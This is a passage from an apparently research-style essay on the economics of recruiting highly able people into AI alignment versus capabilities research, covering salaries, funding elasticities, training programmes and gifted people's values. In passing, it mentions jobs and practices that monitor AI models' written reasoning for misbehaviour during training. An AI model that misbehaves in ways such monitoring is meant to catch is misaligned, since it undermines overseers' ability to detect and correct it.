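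Besides pay, campus recruitment shaped what these students wanted to do, as researchers found when they interviewed 60 students and recent graduates of Harvard and Stanford. According to the Scholars Strategy Network's summary, universities and firms have built a recruiting system that steers students into finance and consulting. Alignment organisations could presumably copy some of these recruiting methods without matching banks' salaries.

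Early career choices tend to last. Economists used online résumés to reconstruct the careers of 11,255 American professionals. After 20 years, three quarters were still in finance if they had started there, or still outside it if they had not. In the same data, more people entered high tech when its career prospects improved relative to those in other industries, and fewer did when investment banking became more attractive.

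### What researchers pay to do the research they like

Someone who has settled on research can still choose between a university, a charity and a company, which might offer very different pay for similar work. The pay a worker gives up for an attractive job, or gets for accepting an unattractive one, is called a compensating differential. If alignment jobs paid less than capabilities jobs, the number of researchers who took them would depend on how much pay each was willing to give up.

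Such differentials are hard to measure because the most able people tend to get both higher pay and nicer jobs. The economist Scott Stern found a way round this in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), by comparing several job offers made to the same biologist. Myers (2024), in *The Economics of Science*, a set of lecture slides, gives Stern's model in a simplified form:

wage = γ + γ(φβ − α) × S

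Here γ is the scientist's ability, measured by what they could earn in a job without science. S is 1 if the job lets them do science and 0 if it doesn't. The scientist's taste for science is α, the firm's revenue from science is β, and the share of that revenue the scientist captures is φ. The scientist accepts lower pay to do science whenever α is greater than φβ.

Suppose α is 0.3, β is 0.4 and φ is 0.25. The bracket is then −0.2, so every scientist gives up 20% of their potential pay to do science. Someone who could otherwise earn $100,000 gets $80,000, and someone who could earn $150,000 gets $120,000. But firms are more eager to offer science jobs to abler people. If only the abler of these two takes one, a pay survey will show $120,000 for science and $100,000 for the alternative, so science will look better paid. Comparing two offers to the same person removes this error because ability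 is the same in both.

As the model predicts, Stern found that the more scientific a job was, the less it paid, but only when he compared offers made to the same person. Jobs where the firm allowed its scientists to publish paid roughly a quarter less. To cancel a 25% discount, a rival that didn't allow publishing would have to offer a third more than the firm that did (1 / 0.75 ≈ 1.33).

The method assumes, as Myers notes, that all the offers are equally serious, that the firms agree about how good the scientist is, and that people with several offers resemble people with one. In *Not All Scientists Pay to Be Scientists* (2014), Sauermann and Roach later asked more than 1,900 doctoral students in science and engineering how much extra pay they would want in exchange for not publishing. Most students preferred to publish, but the extra pay they wanted varied a great deal, and many would give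 up publishing for very little. An average discount of a quarter could therefore include some people who would accept half the pay and others who would accept no cut.

This spread matters for the view that a small share of an enhanced cohort would be enough. If alignment needs only 2% of the cohort, we need to know how much the most willing 2% would give up, and we can learn little about that from Stern's average. Permission to publish is also an imperfect stand-in for working on a problem one thinks is important, since some people may care much more about the purpose of their work than about publishing it. Many also seem to want extra pay for work they consider immoral.

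AI researchers have been moving from universities to companies, which offer them both more money and interesting research. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki et al., 2021) found a growing net flow into industry, especially from elite universities to large technology companies. Researchers with more citations were more likely to leave, as were those who worked on deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems. The share of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada who went into industry also rose, from about 41% in 2011 to about 71% in 2022, according to Stanford University's AI Index.

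The MIT graduates who took jobs in finance had weaker academic records than their classmates, whereas the AI academics who left for companies had stronger records than their colleagues. One explanation is that these companies wanted almost exactly the skills that make a good academic in the field. Researchers also gave up little of what they liked, because many companies let them publish and gave them far more computing power than a university could. If enhanced people like AI research, a technology company may therefore attract them more than a bank would.

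These moves don't show how much of the effect came from pay and how much from computing power. They also don't show whether anyone left alignment, since a professor who joins a company can keep working on it there. Some AI companies now pay researchers several times an academic salary, a much larger gap than the one in Stern's data.

### The price of a new topic

A funder who wants more alignment research could try paying established scientists to change topic. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates how much this costs in medicine. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, lets scientists propose almost any project, but it also issues targeted calls, which set money aside for a narrow topic such as brain tumours in children. Myers inferred the cost from how scientists responded to these calls.

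If changing topic were effortless, scientists would enter whichever competition offered more. Suppose an ordinary application has a 20% chance of winning $500,000, making it worth $100,000 on average, and a targeted application is worth $150,000. More scientists should enter the targeted competition, and each new entrant lowers everyone's chances, until both kinds of application are worth $100,000. If the targeted one settles at $130,000 instead, the $30,000 gap is roughly how much extra expected funding it takes to get an undecided scientist to change topic. Myers found that applicants to targeted calls were more likely to win and received larger awards.

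Myers also modelled scientists' decisions to apply. The online appendix describes about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a targeted call. For each, Myers recorded whether the scientist applied, how much money was on offer, and how similar the call was to the scientist's earlier papers. An algorithm scored similarity by counting shared terms, with more weight on rare ones. Large sums also attract competitors, which makes the effect of money look smaller, so Myers estimated how many competitors each scientist would have expected. Accounting for competitors raised the estimated effect of money by about 70%.

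Even then, an increase of one standard deviation in similarity raised the chance of applying about four times as much as the same increase in money. The effect of similarity was concentrated among scientists already closest to the topic. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

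Myers has stated the cost of getting scientists to change research direction in several ways. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reprints the abstract of his draft, and Dinerstein's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation* (2019) summarises the draft for a general audience. Myers also wrote his own summary for a London School of Economics (LSE) blog.

| Where | Size of the change | Price |
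|---|---|---|
| Draft abstract, on Marginal Revolution | 1 standard deviation | Four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year |
| Dinerstein | 30% less similar | An extra $1 million a year |
| Myers's summary for the LSE | 30% | Roughly $4 million |
| Published abstract | "A small amount" | "A substantial amount" |
| Online appendix | 1 standard deviation | Four times the expected funding |
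| Myers's slides | No fixed size | An elasticity of about 0.1 |

These figures fit together reasonably well. An elasticity of 0.1 means that 1% more expected funding buys a change of about 0.1% in similarity. In a straight line, a change of 30% would then need 300% more funding:

0.1 × 300% = 30%

A 300% increase quadruples the original amount. A 30% change seems to be about one standard deviation, since the draft and Dinerstein give the same price for both.

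The dollar figures are also consistent. If the extra 300% is $1 million a year, the original grant is about $333,000 a year. That is close to the average first-year award in Myers's appendix, about $400,000 including overheads. Dinerstein says targeted grants typically last four years, which would bring the extra to $4 million, though Myers doesn't spell out this step. His $4 million might mean the whole grant instead of the extra, but the whole grant would be about $5.3 million on these numbers, so the conclusion hardly changes.

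Dinerstein also says that scientists want an award about 65% larger than they would otherwise get, which doesn't fit the other figures. An extra $1 million a year is 65% of the original grant only if that grant is about $1.5 million a year, nearly four times the average in the appendix. The fourfold figure, which Myers himself gives, is more reliable.

A change of one standard deviation is small. Myers's example is a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in the same species would be about one standard deviation closer to that work than a typical next project, while testing a DNA vaccine for the monkey equivalent of HIV would be about typical. So the extra $1 million a year would roughly pay for a move from the dengue project to the DNA vaccine project. In his economics example, all of the possible next projects are likewise close to one another,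 as studies of research in the pharmaceutical industry. A number theory professor who took up alignment would probably be moving much further.

But the price is in grant money, which scientists can't take home. An extra $1 million for a laboratory is worth far less to its head than $1 million in salary, so researchers might change topic for much less if the offer were personal. Part of the price is also for equipment. A single instrument in biomedicine often costs more than $100,000, while theoretical alignment research needs little beyond a computer. NIH staff told Myers that they use targeted calls to fill gaps in what the agency funds, and some of those gaps may exist because few scientists like the topics. If so, his estimate combines the cost of getting scientists to change topic with the cost of getting them to do dull work. For these reasons, redirecting a mathematician or computer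 scientist may be cheaper than redirecting a virologist.

The change may not last either. Winners of targeted grants published more papers than applicants of equal quality who lost, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call, but both effects faded after four or five years. Myers suggests that a permanent change of direction might need much larger sums. But he estimates that the scientists who pursue targeted grants may be productive enough to repay the extra cost.

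Other evidence also suggests that changing topic is difficult. FQxI's *Risky Business* describes a study that found that the further scientists move from their earlier work, the worse their papers do. The same was true of scientists who turned to COVID-19 during the pandemic. The pattern held for both younger and older scientists, which suggests that the problem is learning a new field more than lacking a reputation in it. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) still describe adjustment costs as large, and cite newer work alongside Myers's.

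Scientists who do move often had funding that left them room to try something new. In Physics Today's *The promises and perils of a mid career pivot*, the physicist Mark Raizen said that leaving his field was hard because he had funding, a reputation and familiar colleagues there. Unrestricted money from an endowed chair let him try something else, and the new work required no expensive equipment. For *Why researchers change direction*, Coburn interviewed 21 biomedical researchers, and many of those who had changed direction credited funding that gave them a "protected space". Coburn concludes that funders who want to redirect research need to offer more than money for a particular problem. Flexible grants and tolerance of failure also help.

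Job security may matter for the same reason. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered academics hypothetical grants of different sizes and lengths. Longer grants made people more willing to take risks, but only if they already had tenure. This fits the earlier suggestion that mathematicians might prefer the promise of a permanent post to a two-year alignment grant, and it suggests that even a five-year grant wouldn't fully substitute for a permanent post.

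### Why the result cuts both ways

On Myers's figures, persuading 100 established scientists to move one standard deviation toward alignment would cost an extra $100 million a year, and many of them might later move back toward their old topics. But the difficulty of changing topics would also help alignment keep the people it already has. An AI company would face a similar problem if it wanted an alignment theorist to work on computer chips. This difficulty is smaller when the topics are close. Someone who studies how to train models from human feedback could move between alignment and capabilities without having to learn much.

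A low rate of response can still fill a small field. Myers counted about 140,000 potential applicants, and the average chance that one of them would apply to a given call was 0.055%:

140,000 × 0.000547 ≈ 77 applicants per call

Seventy-seven more researchers would increase the technical AI safety workforce by about 13%, based on McAleese's count of 604 full-time equivalents. But most of the scientists who responded to the NIH's funding calls were already working on something similar. Alignment is much newer and probably has fewer related fields to recruit from, although machine learning is one of them.

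Unlike Myers's scientists, most members of an enhanced cohort would be choosing a first field. An 18-year-old has no laboratory to re-equip, no half-finished papers and no reputation to lose, so a modest amount of money or a good teacher could have a large effect on that choice. This is encouraging for alignment funders, but AI companies could benefit just as easily, and they have more money. MIT's graduates went from finance and consulting to information technology within ten years. A cohort born in 2035 would begin its careers in the 2050s, and nobody knows which industry will be recruiting hardest then.

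This applies only to methods that act before birth. If someone finds a way to enhance adults, the first users could well be mid-career scientists, who have the usual reasons to stay where they are. Greater ability would help them learn a new field faster, making a switch somewhat easier, but it would also give them a reason to stay by making them more productive in their old field.

There is some direct evidence that funding affects who starts a doctorate. The NIH's budget grew very quickly between 1998 and 2003. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* (Blume-Kohout and Clack, 2013) compared enrolment in biomedical doctorates with the job market and the supply of NIH-funded places. Students responded to the job market at the time they enrolled, even though a doctorate can take six years or more. Enrolment followed the number of funded traineeships, fellowships and research assistantships especially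 closely.

The simplest explanation is that many people would like to do a doctorate and start one when somebody will pay for it. If so, much of what looks like a lack of interest in alignment could be a lack of places, as it may have been for the olympiad contestants from poorer countries. The comparison with biomedicine isn't exact, because biomedicine was already a large, respected field with university departments that could take more students, and alignment has few such departments. Blume-Kohout and Clack looked at the total number of students, so we can't tell from their results whether the money attracted people from other sciences or people who would otherwise have left science. Alignment would gain recruits either way, but funding would also slow AI capabilities research only if it drew students who would otherwise have worked on it.

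Interruptions in funding can drive young researchers out of their jobs. Tham, Staudt and Perlman (2024) used American tax and census records to follow people employed on NIH grants whose renewal was more than 30 days late. In laboratories that depended on one major grant, the delay made people 3 percentage points (40%) more likely to have no job in the United States. Those who kept working in the country earned 20% less than people whose funding had continued, and the largest losses were among trainees and other junior staff. Good Science Project's *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding* calls the study the first detailed look at how such delays affect people's jobs.

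Young scientists' plans can change quickly as well. In *Before the Exodus*, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026) found that barely half of the young scientists they surveyed in the United States expected to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from how they had felt six months earlier. Some of the rest will stay anyway, but a drop of that size in half a year suggests that early-career researchers pay close attention to whether there will be a job for them.

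Training new researchers is also cheaper than moving established ones. If a doctorate costs $70,000 a year for five years, the $4 million that would move one established scientist by one standard deviation would pay for about 11 doctorates. Even if half of the graduates left for capabilities work, five or six would remain, although they would take years to become as productive as the scientist. Enhanced graduates might take less time, and each might be worth more.

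The funding would have to arrive before the cohort settled into other fields. A member who found no alignment places at 22 would probably have a laboratory and a reputation in another field by 35. Alignment funders would then have to pay something like Myers's prices to recruit that person, or offer the kind of security that let Raizen move.

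## Pay and career paths in alignment and capabilities research

The largest AI companies give salary ranges in their job advertisements, so we can compare what one employer pays for alignment and for capabilities.

### Salaries inside one company

OpenAI seems to pay about the same for alignment and capabilities research. Its *Researcher, Alignment* job involves running experiments on whether AI systems follow human intent, and *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability* involves checking whether a model's written reasoning, or "chain of thought", reveals misbehaviour. Three more jobs are in safety teams whose work overlaps with alignment. *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* covers training AI agents to avoid harmful actions, *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* covers safeguards against misuse and misalignment, and *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* covers catching unsafe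 behaviour early in training.

On the capabilities side, OpenAI advertised two jobs that involve reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by rewarding good results: *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, RL/Reasoning* and *Researcher, Synthetic RL*. It also advertised for a research team called Personal AGI North Stars, which sounds like capabilities work.

The midpoints of the five alignment and safety pay ranges average $385,000, about 2% less than the $393,000 average for the three capabilities ranges. Without the North Stars job, the alignment average is slightly higher than the capabilities average.

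Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pays more for some capabilities work. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* offered $350,000 to $500,000. In April, Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Machine Learning (Reinforcement Learning)* offered $500,000 to $850,000, so the lowest salary for reinforcement learning equalled the highest for alignment. The midpoint was 59% higher:

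675,000 / 425,000 ≈ 1.59

Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Code RL (Reinforcement Learning)* (2026), a job training models to write software, had the same range in August.

The January ranges were lower and closer together. Anthropic then offered at most $340,000 for the alignment job, which was the minimum in its listing for *Research Engineer, Pre-training*. (Pre-training is the first and largest stage of building a language model.) But its listing for *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, a job studying how models compute their answers, went up to $560,000.

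The table gives salaries in thousands of dollars a year, without equity.

| Employer | Job | Type of work | Month in 2026 | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Alignment | Alignment | – | 295–500 |
| OpenAI | CoT Monitorability | Alignment | August | 250–445 |
| OpenAI | Agent Safety | Safety | September | 380–500 |
| OpenAI | Frontier Risk Mitigations | Safety | August | 295–445 |
| OpenAI | Pretraining Safety | Safety | June | 295–445 |
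| OpenAI | RL/Reasoning | Capabilities | – | 295–445 |
| OpenAI | Synthetic RL | Capabilities | October | 295–445 |
| OpenAI | Personal AGI North Stars | Probably capabilities | June | 380–500 |
| Anthropic | Alignment Science | Alignment | January | 315–340 |
| Anthropic | Interpretability | Alignment | January | 315–560 |
| Anthropic | Pre-training | Capabilities | January | 340–425 |
| Anthropic | Alignment Science | Alignment | March | 350–500 |
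| Anthropic | Reinforcement Learning | Capabilities | April | 500–850 |
| Anthropic | Code RL | Capabilities | August | 500–850 |

Anthropic's 59% pay gap between reinforcement learning and alignment jobs probably overstates the difference for similar people. The midpoint of the Alignment Science pay range rose by 30% between January and March, and may have risen again since. The reinforcement learning jobs may also be more senior, because Anthropic looks for industry experience in machine learning research when hiring for them but asks alignment candidates only for "some experience" of empirical AI research.

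Anthropic has since advertised interpretability research at $350,000 to $850,000. The maximum is the same as for reinforcement learning, so the company will apparently pay just as much for some safety work. Perhaps its pay depends on how hard the skills are to find.

If the gap were real, a researcher choosing alignment over reinforcement learning would give up 37% of the salary. Stern's biologists gave up less, a quarter, for jobs that let them publish. The alignment job would still pay very well by most standards. Its minimum salary of $350,000 is about twice the median income of men in SMPY's top cohort at age 50, though inflation since 2017 accounts for some of the difference. Anthropic asks for only a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, so an enhanced 22-year-old could apply.

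### The part of pay that nobody advertises

Both companies also pay in shares, but neither states how much. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates in *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) that most researchers at the leading AI companies earn about a million dollars a year in total, though it calls its figures "ballpark estimates". At that total, a researcher with a $400,000 salary would have to get the other $600,000 from shares and bonuses.

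Researchers with the same salary could therefore have different total pay. If two researchers each had a $400,000 salary, but one received $600,000 in shares and the other $1 million, the second would earn 40% more. OpenAI's salary ranges aren't enough to rule this out.

Equity also gives alignment researchers a reason to want the company to grow. If they concluded that it should stop training larger models, they would be favoring a policy that would lower the value of their own shares. Sinclair's Razor therefore seems to apply to alignment staff too. Some of the money could still support alignment elsewhere, since Anthropic offers to match employees' donations of equity.

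### Alignment outside the AI companies

Most alignment researchers probably work outside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The three companies employ only about 14% of the technical researchers in McAleese's count, though he may have undercounted their staff.

Epoch AI puts a postdoctoral researcher's pay at around $50,000 a year. The lowest salary in the table, $250,000, is five times that. The training programme MATS, short for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, is another common way into the field. For its 12-week session in summer 2026, MATS offered a stipend of $15,000, along with housing, meals and travel:

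$15,000 × 52 / 12 = $65,000 a year

The choice of employer affects pay much more than the choice between alignment and capabilities. A mathematician who turns down an AI company to work at a university loses most of the salary, whether they do alignment theory or speculative capabilities theory (Blue research). Money draws people in both fields out of theory and into experiments on large models.

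Taste in work might have the opposite effect. If very smart people like to work alone on puzzles, as Benson-Tilsen suggests, neither alignment nor capabilities jobs at companies would suit them especially well. Anthropic wants people for its alignment team who "prefer fast-moving collaborative projects to extensive solo efforts". In advertisements for both kinds of job, it says it values impact more than "smaller and more specific puzzles".

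### Why a few researchers earn so much

In 2025, Meta reportedly offered top OpenAI researchers packages worth $100 million. Epoch AI calls these offers "alleged" and estimates that the best-paid researchers make more than $30 million a year. It attributes such high pay to what the economist Sherwin Rosen called the "superstar effect", in which a small difference in ability can lead to a huge difference in pay.

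The effect occurs only when one person's work reaches a very large market and employers can't make up for lower quality by hiring more people. Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the London Olympics by 0.12 seconds and got nearly all the attention, and no number of slower sprinters could have replaced him. Plumbers don't reach a large market, because each can only fix one sink at a time.

AI research seems to meet both conditions. According to Epoch AI, ChatGPT has almost a billion users and runs on a handful of models, so one researcher's improvement can reach all of them. Computing power is also scarce, which limits how many experiments a company can run. Epoch AI imagines a company with room for ten large experiments at a time. A very good researcher gets insights from two of them, and a star from three. Hiring more very good researchers helps little, because they tend to find the same two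 insights.

The value of the third insight depends on what the experiments cost. If ten experiments cost $1 billion, the very good researcher's insights cost $500 million each:

$1 billion / 2 = $500 million

At that rate, the company would have to spend about another $500 million on computing to get the insight that the star finds at no extra cost. If the ten experiments cost only $10 million, the same difference in skill would be worth about $5 million. These costs are made up, but they illustrate why a large computing budget can justify such a large salary.

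Epoch AI also gives other reasons for the high pay. Companies that think they are in a race will pay a lot for a slightly better chance of winning. Top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that their new employer hasn't run, and many manage teams. Epoch AI acknowledges that nobody has a good way to measure a researcher's quality, so it's hard to tell how much of the pay comes from the superstar effect.

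It is unclear whether any alignment specialist received a comparable offer; Epoch AI mentions none. Offers would probably be smaller if alignment experiments use less computing or their results add less to revenue. But some alignment work affects a company's most expensive projects. OpenAI, for example, monitors the written reasoning of models in its largest reinforcement learning runs and uses the problems it finds to improve the training. A researcher who did that slightly better than anyone else could be worth a great deal to the company.

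What would happen to these salaries if amplification produced many more stars? In a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty that Epoch AI describes, researchers search for ideas independently, and each finds them at a rate proportional to how many are left. Suppose each equally able researcher finds 10% of the remaining ideas. The first finds 10% of the original stock, and the twentieth finds:

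10% × 0.9^19 ≈ 1.4%

A company that already had nineteen such people would gain much less from the twentieth, and would presumably pay much less. A large enhanced cohort would therefore reduce the pay premium that draws its members into capabilities. This might take a while, because the first few to graduate would still be rare. Epoch AI also expects star pay to rise as more people use AI and researchers direct large numbers of AI systems.

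This weakens the view that a small share would be enough, because the few exceptional people it depends on are the ones who would get the $30 million offers. OpenAI's equal pay ranges may describe the choice facing a typical recruit but not the one facing the best ten in a cohort. But if Epoch AI is right that the stars are only slightly better, alignment teams could lose a bidding war and still hire someone nearly as good for far less.

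### How many more people alignment could take

Alignment programmes already turn away most of their applicants. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 2,203 people applied to MATS in summer 2026 and 126 (5.7%) received offers. A language model first removed clearly unqualified applicants, leaving 1,991. Scoring reduced these to 804, who then applied to particular mentors. Mentors interviewed or tested 519 and ranked 189 as people they might take. The 63 ranked applicants who did not receive an offer went on a waiting list.

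So mentors would have considered taking at least 50% more people. The true surplus is probably larger. MATS let more people through the first stage than it needed, then used the scores to cut the pool to a size mentors had time to review. Some of the 1,187 people it rejected in that cut may have been good enough, though many surely weren't.

An enhanced mathematician might not score well. For experimental research, the programme's largest track, MATS calculated a composite score:

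Composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution makes up 35% of the total score and is split into machine learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and mathematics (20%), so mathematics makes up 7% of the total. MATS also multiplied the research skills score by 0.60 if the applicant's experience was in a distant field.

Suppose every score runs from 0 to 1. A brilliant number theorist gets 1 for research and mathematics, 0.2 for machine learning, 0.4 for software and 0.7 for soft skills. A competent machine learning graduate gets 0.7 for research, 0.8 for both kinds of engineering, 0.5 for mathematics and 0.7 for soft skills:

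Number theorist: 0.50 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.42 + 0.15 × 0.7 ≈ 0.55

Graduate: 0.50 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.74 + 0.15 × 0.7 ≈ 0.71

The formula makes sense for choosing people who can start experiments within a week, but it would be a poor way to find someone with the idea the field is missing.

The number theorist could apply for theory instead, but it has fewer positions. Of the 687 applicants who chose theory as one of their tracks, 36 received offers, and some of those offers may have been for other kinds of research. The theory organisations on McAleese's list have only 12 full-time equivalents, so a few dozen enhanced recruits could easily outnumber the theory jobs, even including those at universities and AI companies.

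Mentors are scarce too. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors per session. If 2,000 enhanced people wanted training at the same time, MATS would need about 1,670 mentors at that ratio, nearly three times the number of people McAleese counted in the whole technical field. Training them in stages would reduce the number of mentors needed at once. MATS is moving to three sessions a year. With 120 fellows in each, it would train 360 people a year and take between five and six years to train 2,000.

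Jobs after training may be the tighter limit. At McAleese's estimated annual growth rate of 21%, a field of 604 people adds about 127 a year, or roughly one for every three MATS fellows. The comparison is crude, partly because some fellows already have jobs or go into policy. New organisations can also create jobs. MATS reports in a recruitment post that 10% of alumni who finished before 2025 had co-founded active start-ups in AI safety or security, including Apollo Research, which had become a well-known employer of other alumni.

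Money for training seems less of a problem. In the summer 2026 programme, each fellow's stipend and $12,000 computing budget total $27,000. The reported $100 million for one researcher would cover both for about 3,700 fellows, though not their housing, meals or staff support.

OpenAI listed 817 vacancies in July 2026, more than McAleese's total for technical AI safety worldwide. Most weren't for researchers, and some were for salespeople and data centre designers. But a company that recruits on this scale could hire enhanced people more quickly than alignment non-profits could, and could assign them to either alignment or capabilities work.

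### What trained people went on to do

Most people who complete alignment training seem to stay in the field. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, about 56 of 72 respondents (78%) were doing alignment work and one (1.4%) was doing capabilities work.

One person is too few for a reliable percentage. By the same one-in-twenty test as for SMPY's survey, the true share in capabilities could be as high as about 6% even if the 72 were a random sample. But alumni chose whether to reply, and someone who had joined a capabilities team would have had less reason to fill in an alignment programme's questionnaire and might have been embarrassed to.

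A newer survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. MATS warns that it, too, mostly reached engaged and successful alumni. The results by session cover 106 of them, and adding up the sessions gives about 101 people at AI safety organisations (95%) and 86 at leading AI companies (81%). At least 81 people must be in both groups:

101 + 86 − 106 = 81

Perhaps the survey counted a company's safety staff twice, or let people name more than one employer. MATS's own summary gives a lower figure for safety organisations, 50% to 80% or more, which is hard to reconcile with 95%. The survey also doesn't separate capabilities staff at the companies from alignment staff, so we can't use it to update the 1.4%.

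MATS reports in its recruitment posts that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. This is close to the 2024 result, but it covers a wider field than alignment and comes from an advertisement. The other 20% are unaccounted for. If half of them had gone into capabilities, there would still be eight alumni in safety or security for each one in capabilities, far above the break-even ratio of 0.06.

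But these people had already chosen to apply to an alignment programme, so their careers are much better evidence of whether recruits stay than of how many members of an enhanced cohort would apply.

Asked in MATS's 2025 survey how the programme had helped them, 32 alumni named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Enhanced people might learn the skills on their own, but they would still need to become known to employers.

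### Moving between alignment and capabilities

An enhanced researcher might switch between alignment and capabilities research after their first job, because the skills overlap so much. Experience with reinforcement learning and with Kubernetes, a system for running programs on many computers, helps a candidate for both Anthropic's alignment job and its reinforcement learning job. An alignment researcher who moved to the reinforcement learning job might get a large pay rise, since the midpoint of its salary range is $250,000 higher. At OpenAI, salary gives researchers little reason to move in either direction.

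Employers also recruit people into safety from other work. OpenAI's agent safety team doesn't require earlier safety experience, and it welcomes people who have only recently come to see alignment as critical. OpenAI will also consider people from model training for its monitoring work. So a capabilities researcher who changed their mind about the danger at 30 could probably find an alignment job without going back to university. That makes the foresight argument more plausible, because people wouldn't need to see the danger before choosing their first job.

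The advertisements show that these moves are possible, but not how often they happen. Counting them would be difficult because some jobs combine alignment and capabilities work. OpenAI describes its reasoning job as advancing "AI alignment and capabilities", and it expects its synthetic data team to improve both. Someone in such a team could gradually shift from one to the other as the company's priorities changed, without getting a new job title.

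Companies could also move many researchers at once if their priorities changed. If a serious accident led them to transfer 5% of an assumed 10,000 capabilities researchers to alignment, those 500 people would increase the number of alignment researchers by more than 80%. Companies could do that within months, long before a child enhanced before birth could start work.

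## Whether ability shapes values and views of AI risk

Alignment and capabilities jobs at OpenAI pay about the same, so a researcher's choice between them may depend mostly on their values and how dangerous they think AI is. If the argument from foresight is right, abler people would see the danger more clearly. The pessimistic view is that abler people want much the same things as everyone else and are better at getting them.

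### What the very able value

Some SMPY participants took the Study of Values when they were about 13. This questionnaire compares six kinds of value: theoretical, economic, aesthetic, social, political and religious. The social scale is the closest to altruism, since it measures concern for other people.

*Psychological Constellations Assessed at Age 13 Predict Distinct Forms of Eminence* (Bernstein, Lubinski and Benbow, 2019) followed 677 of these participants, all from about the top 1% in ability, to age 50. About 12% had become eminent, such as by earning a full professorship at a research-intensive university, a top job at a Fortune 500 company or a major journalism award. Values and SAT scores from age 13 together predicted whether someone's eminence would be in science and technology, in the humanities and social sciences, or in other fields such as medicine, law and business. The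 same approach worked for 605 science and engineering graduate students, whose values SMPY had measured at 25.

SMPY's researchers also used the same SAT scores and values questionnaire to predict participants' degrees at 23, and the two together predicted better than either did alone. If high ability came with one particular set of values, the questionnaire would have added little to the SAT scores.

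Brasher (2019), in *Gifted kids turn 50*, reports an example from Bernstein of two children who are equally good at mathematics. The one with strong theoretical values and weak social and religious ones is more likely to excel in a university laboratory, while the one with stronger economic and social values is more likely to do something like start a software company.

Alignment and capabilities research both count as science and technology, so we can't tell from the study which of them either child would choose. Weak social values might make the first child indifferent to the danger from AI, or the child might work on alignment because the problem is interesting. The questionnaire also scores the six values relative to each other, so a child who loves theory gets lower scores on everything else but may still care about other people as much as other children do.

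At 50, SMPY's top 1 in 10,000 rated the importance of dozens of aspects of work and life. Men, on average, gave more weight than women to a high income, making an impact, taking risks and being the best in their field. They were more inclined to think that society should invest in them because their ideas were better than most people's. Women gave more weight to part-time work, close relationships, and time for family and community, and cared more that nobody should go without. Both gave about the same weight to developing their intellectual interests and improving the human condition. SMPY's two oldest cohorts showed a similar pattern. ETH-WPF's *Life Paths of Math Fe/male Talents* quotes the finding that men had "stronger preferences for high-impact careers", while women gave more time to family and community.

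These are averages, and individuals varied a lot. SMPY's researchers think gifted people's abilities and interests are about as diverse as everyone else's. Priorities may also change with circumstances. When SMPY surveyed people in their mid-thirties, the differences between men and women were larger among parents than among people without children.

Work was not the centre of most of these lives. SMPY asked people at 50 what made their lives worth living, and counted how many mentioned work and how many mentioned family:

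| Group | Work, men | Work, women | Family, men | Family, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 12% | 14% | 60% | 69% |
| Top 1 in 200 | 20% | 18% | 60% | 66% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 18% | 25% | 68% | 75% |
| Graduate students in science and engineering | 21% | 23% | 65% | 74% |

The answers show little trend with ability. The top 1 in 10,000 mentioned work more often than the top 1 in 100, but they also mentioned family more often, and the less able graduate students gave almost the same answers as the top 1 in 10,000.

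Over the previous 15 years, the profoundly gifted men had averaged 48 hours a week on their careers and the women 44. A quarter of the women and fewer than a tenth of the men said they wouldn't work 40 hours a week even in their ideal job. If an enhanced cohort were half women and answered the same way, up to about one in six of its members would be unwilling to work full time on alignment, however important they thought it was.

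The survey also tested generosity by letting participants keep a $20 gift card or donate the $20 to a scholarship fund that sends talented teenagers from poor families to Vanderbilt's summer programmes. About 70% donated, as did a similar share of the former graduate students. But $20 is very little to someone with an income of $170,000, and the money went to teenagers much like the participants when they were young.

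Personality tests don't seem to reveal a distinctive type either. In *Ordinary extraordinary*, Likhanov, Tsigeman and colleagues (2020) compared personality and behavioural difficulties in 973 teenagers selected for their performance in science and mathematics and 1,261 who were not selected. They call the group differences "elusive" in their subtitle.

So very able people don't appear to share values that would send most of them to either side, which fits their varied careers.

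### Patience and cooperation

Most of the benefits of alignment research lie in the future, so patience might affect who chooses it. Psychologists measure patience by offering people a choice between, say, $50 now and $100 in a year. *Delay Discounting and Intelligence* (Shamosh and Gray, 2008) combined 24 studies of such choices and found a correlation of about 0.23 between intelligence and patience.

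This is a real but modest relationship. Consider two people whose IQs are 30 points (two standard deviations) apart. On average, the abler one would be 0.46 standard deviations more patient:

2 × 0.23 = 0.46

People with the same IQ differ in patience much more than that. If both traits follow normal curves, the abler of the two would be more patient about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Patience with one's own money is also only loosely related to concern for strangers. For example, a patient person might spend ten years building up shares in an AI company.

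*Are Smarter Groups More Cooperative?* (Jones, 2008) gathered 36 experiments in which American students played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player does better by cheating in any single round but both do better if they keep cooperating. Students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every additional 100 points in their university's average SAT score.

That seems encouraging for Benson-Tilsen's stag hunt, in which people work toward a good future only if they expect others to join in. But cooperating in a repeated game can be entirely selfish, because a player who cheats loses the partner's future help. Alignment research mainly benefits strangers who will never return the favour. Jones also compared universities rather than individuals, and universities with high SAT scores differ from others in many ways.

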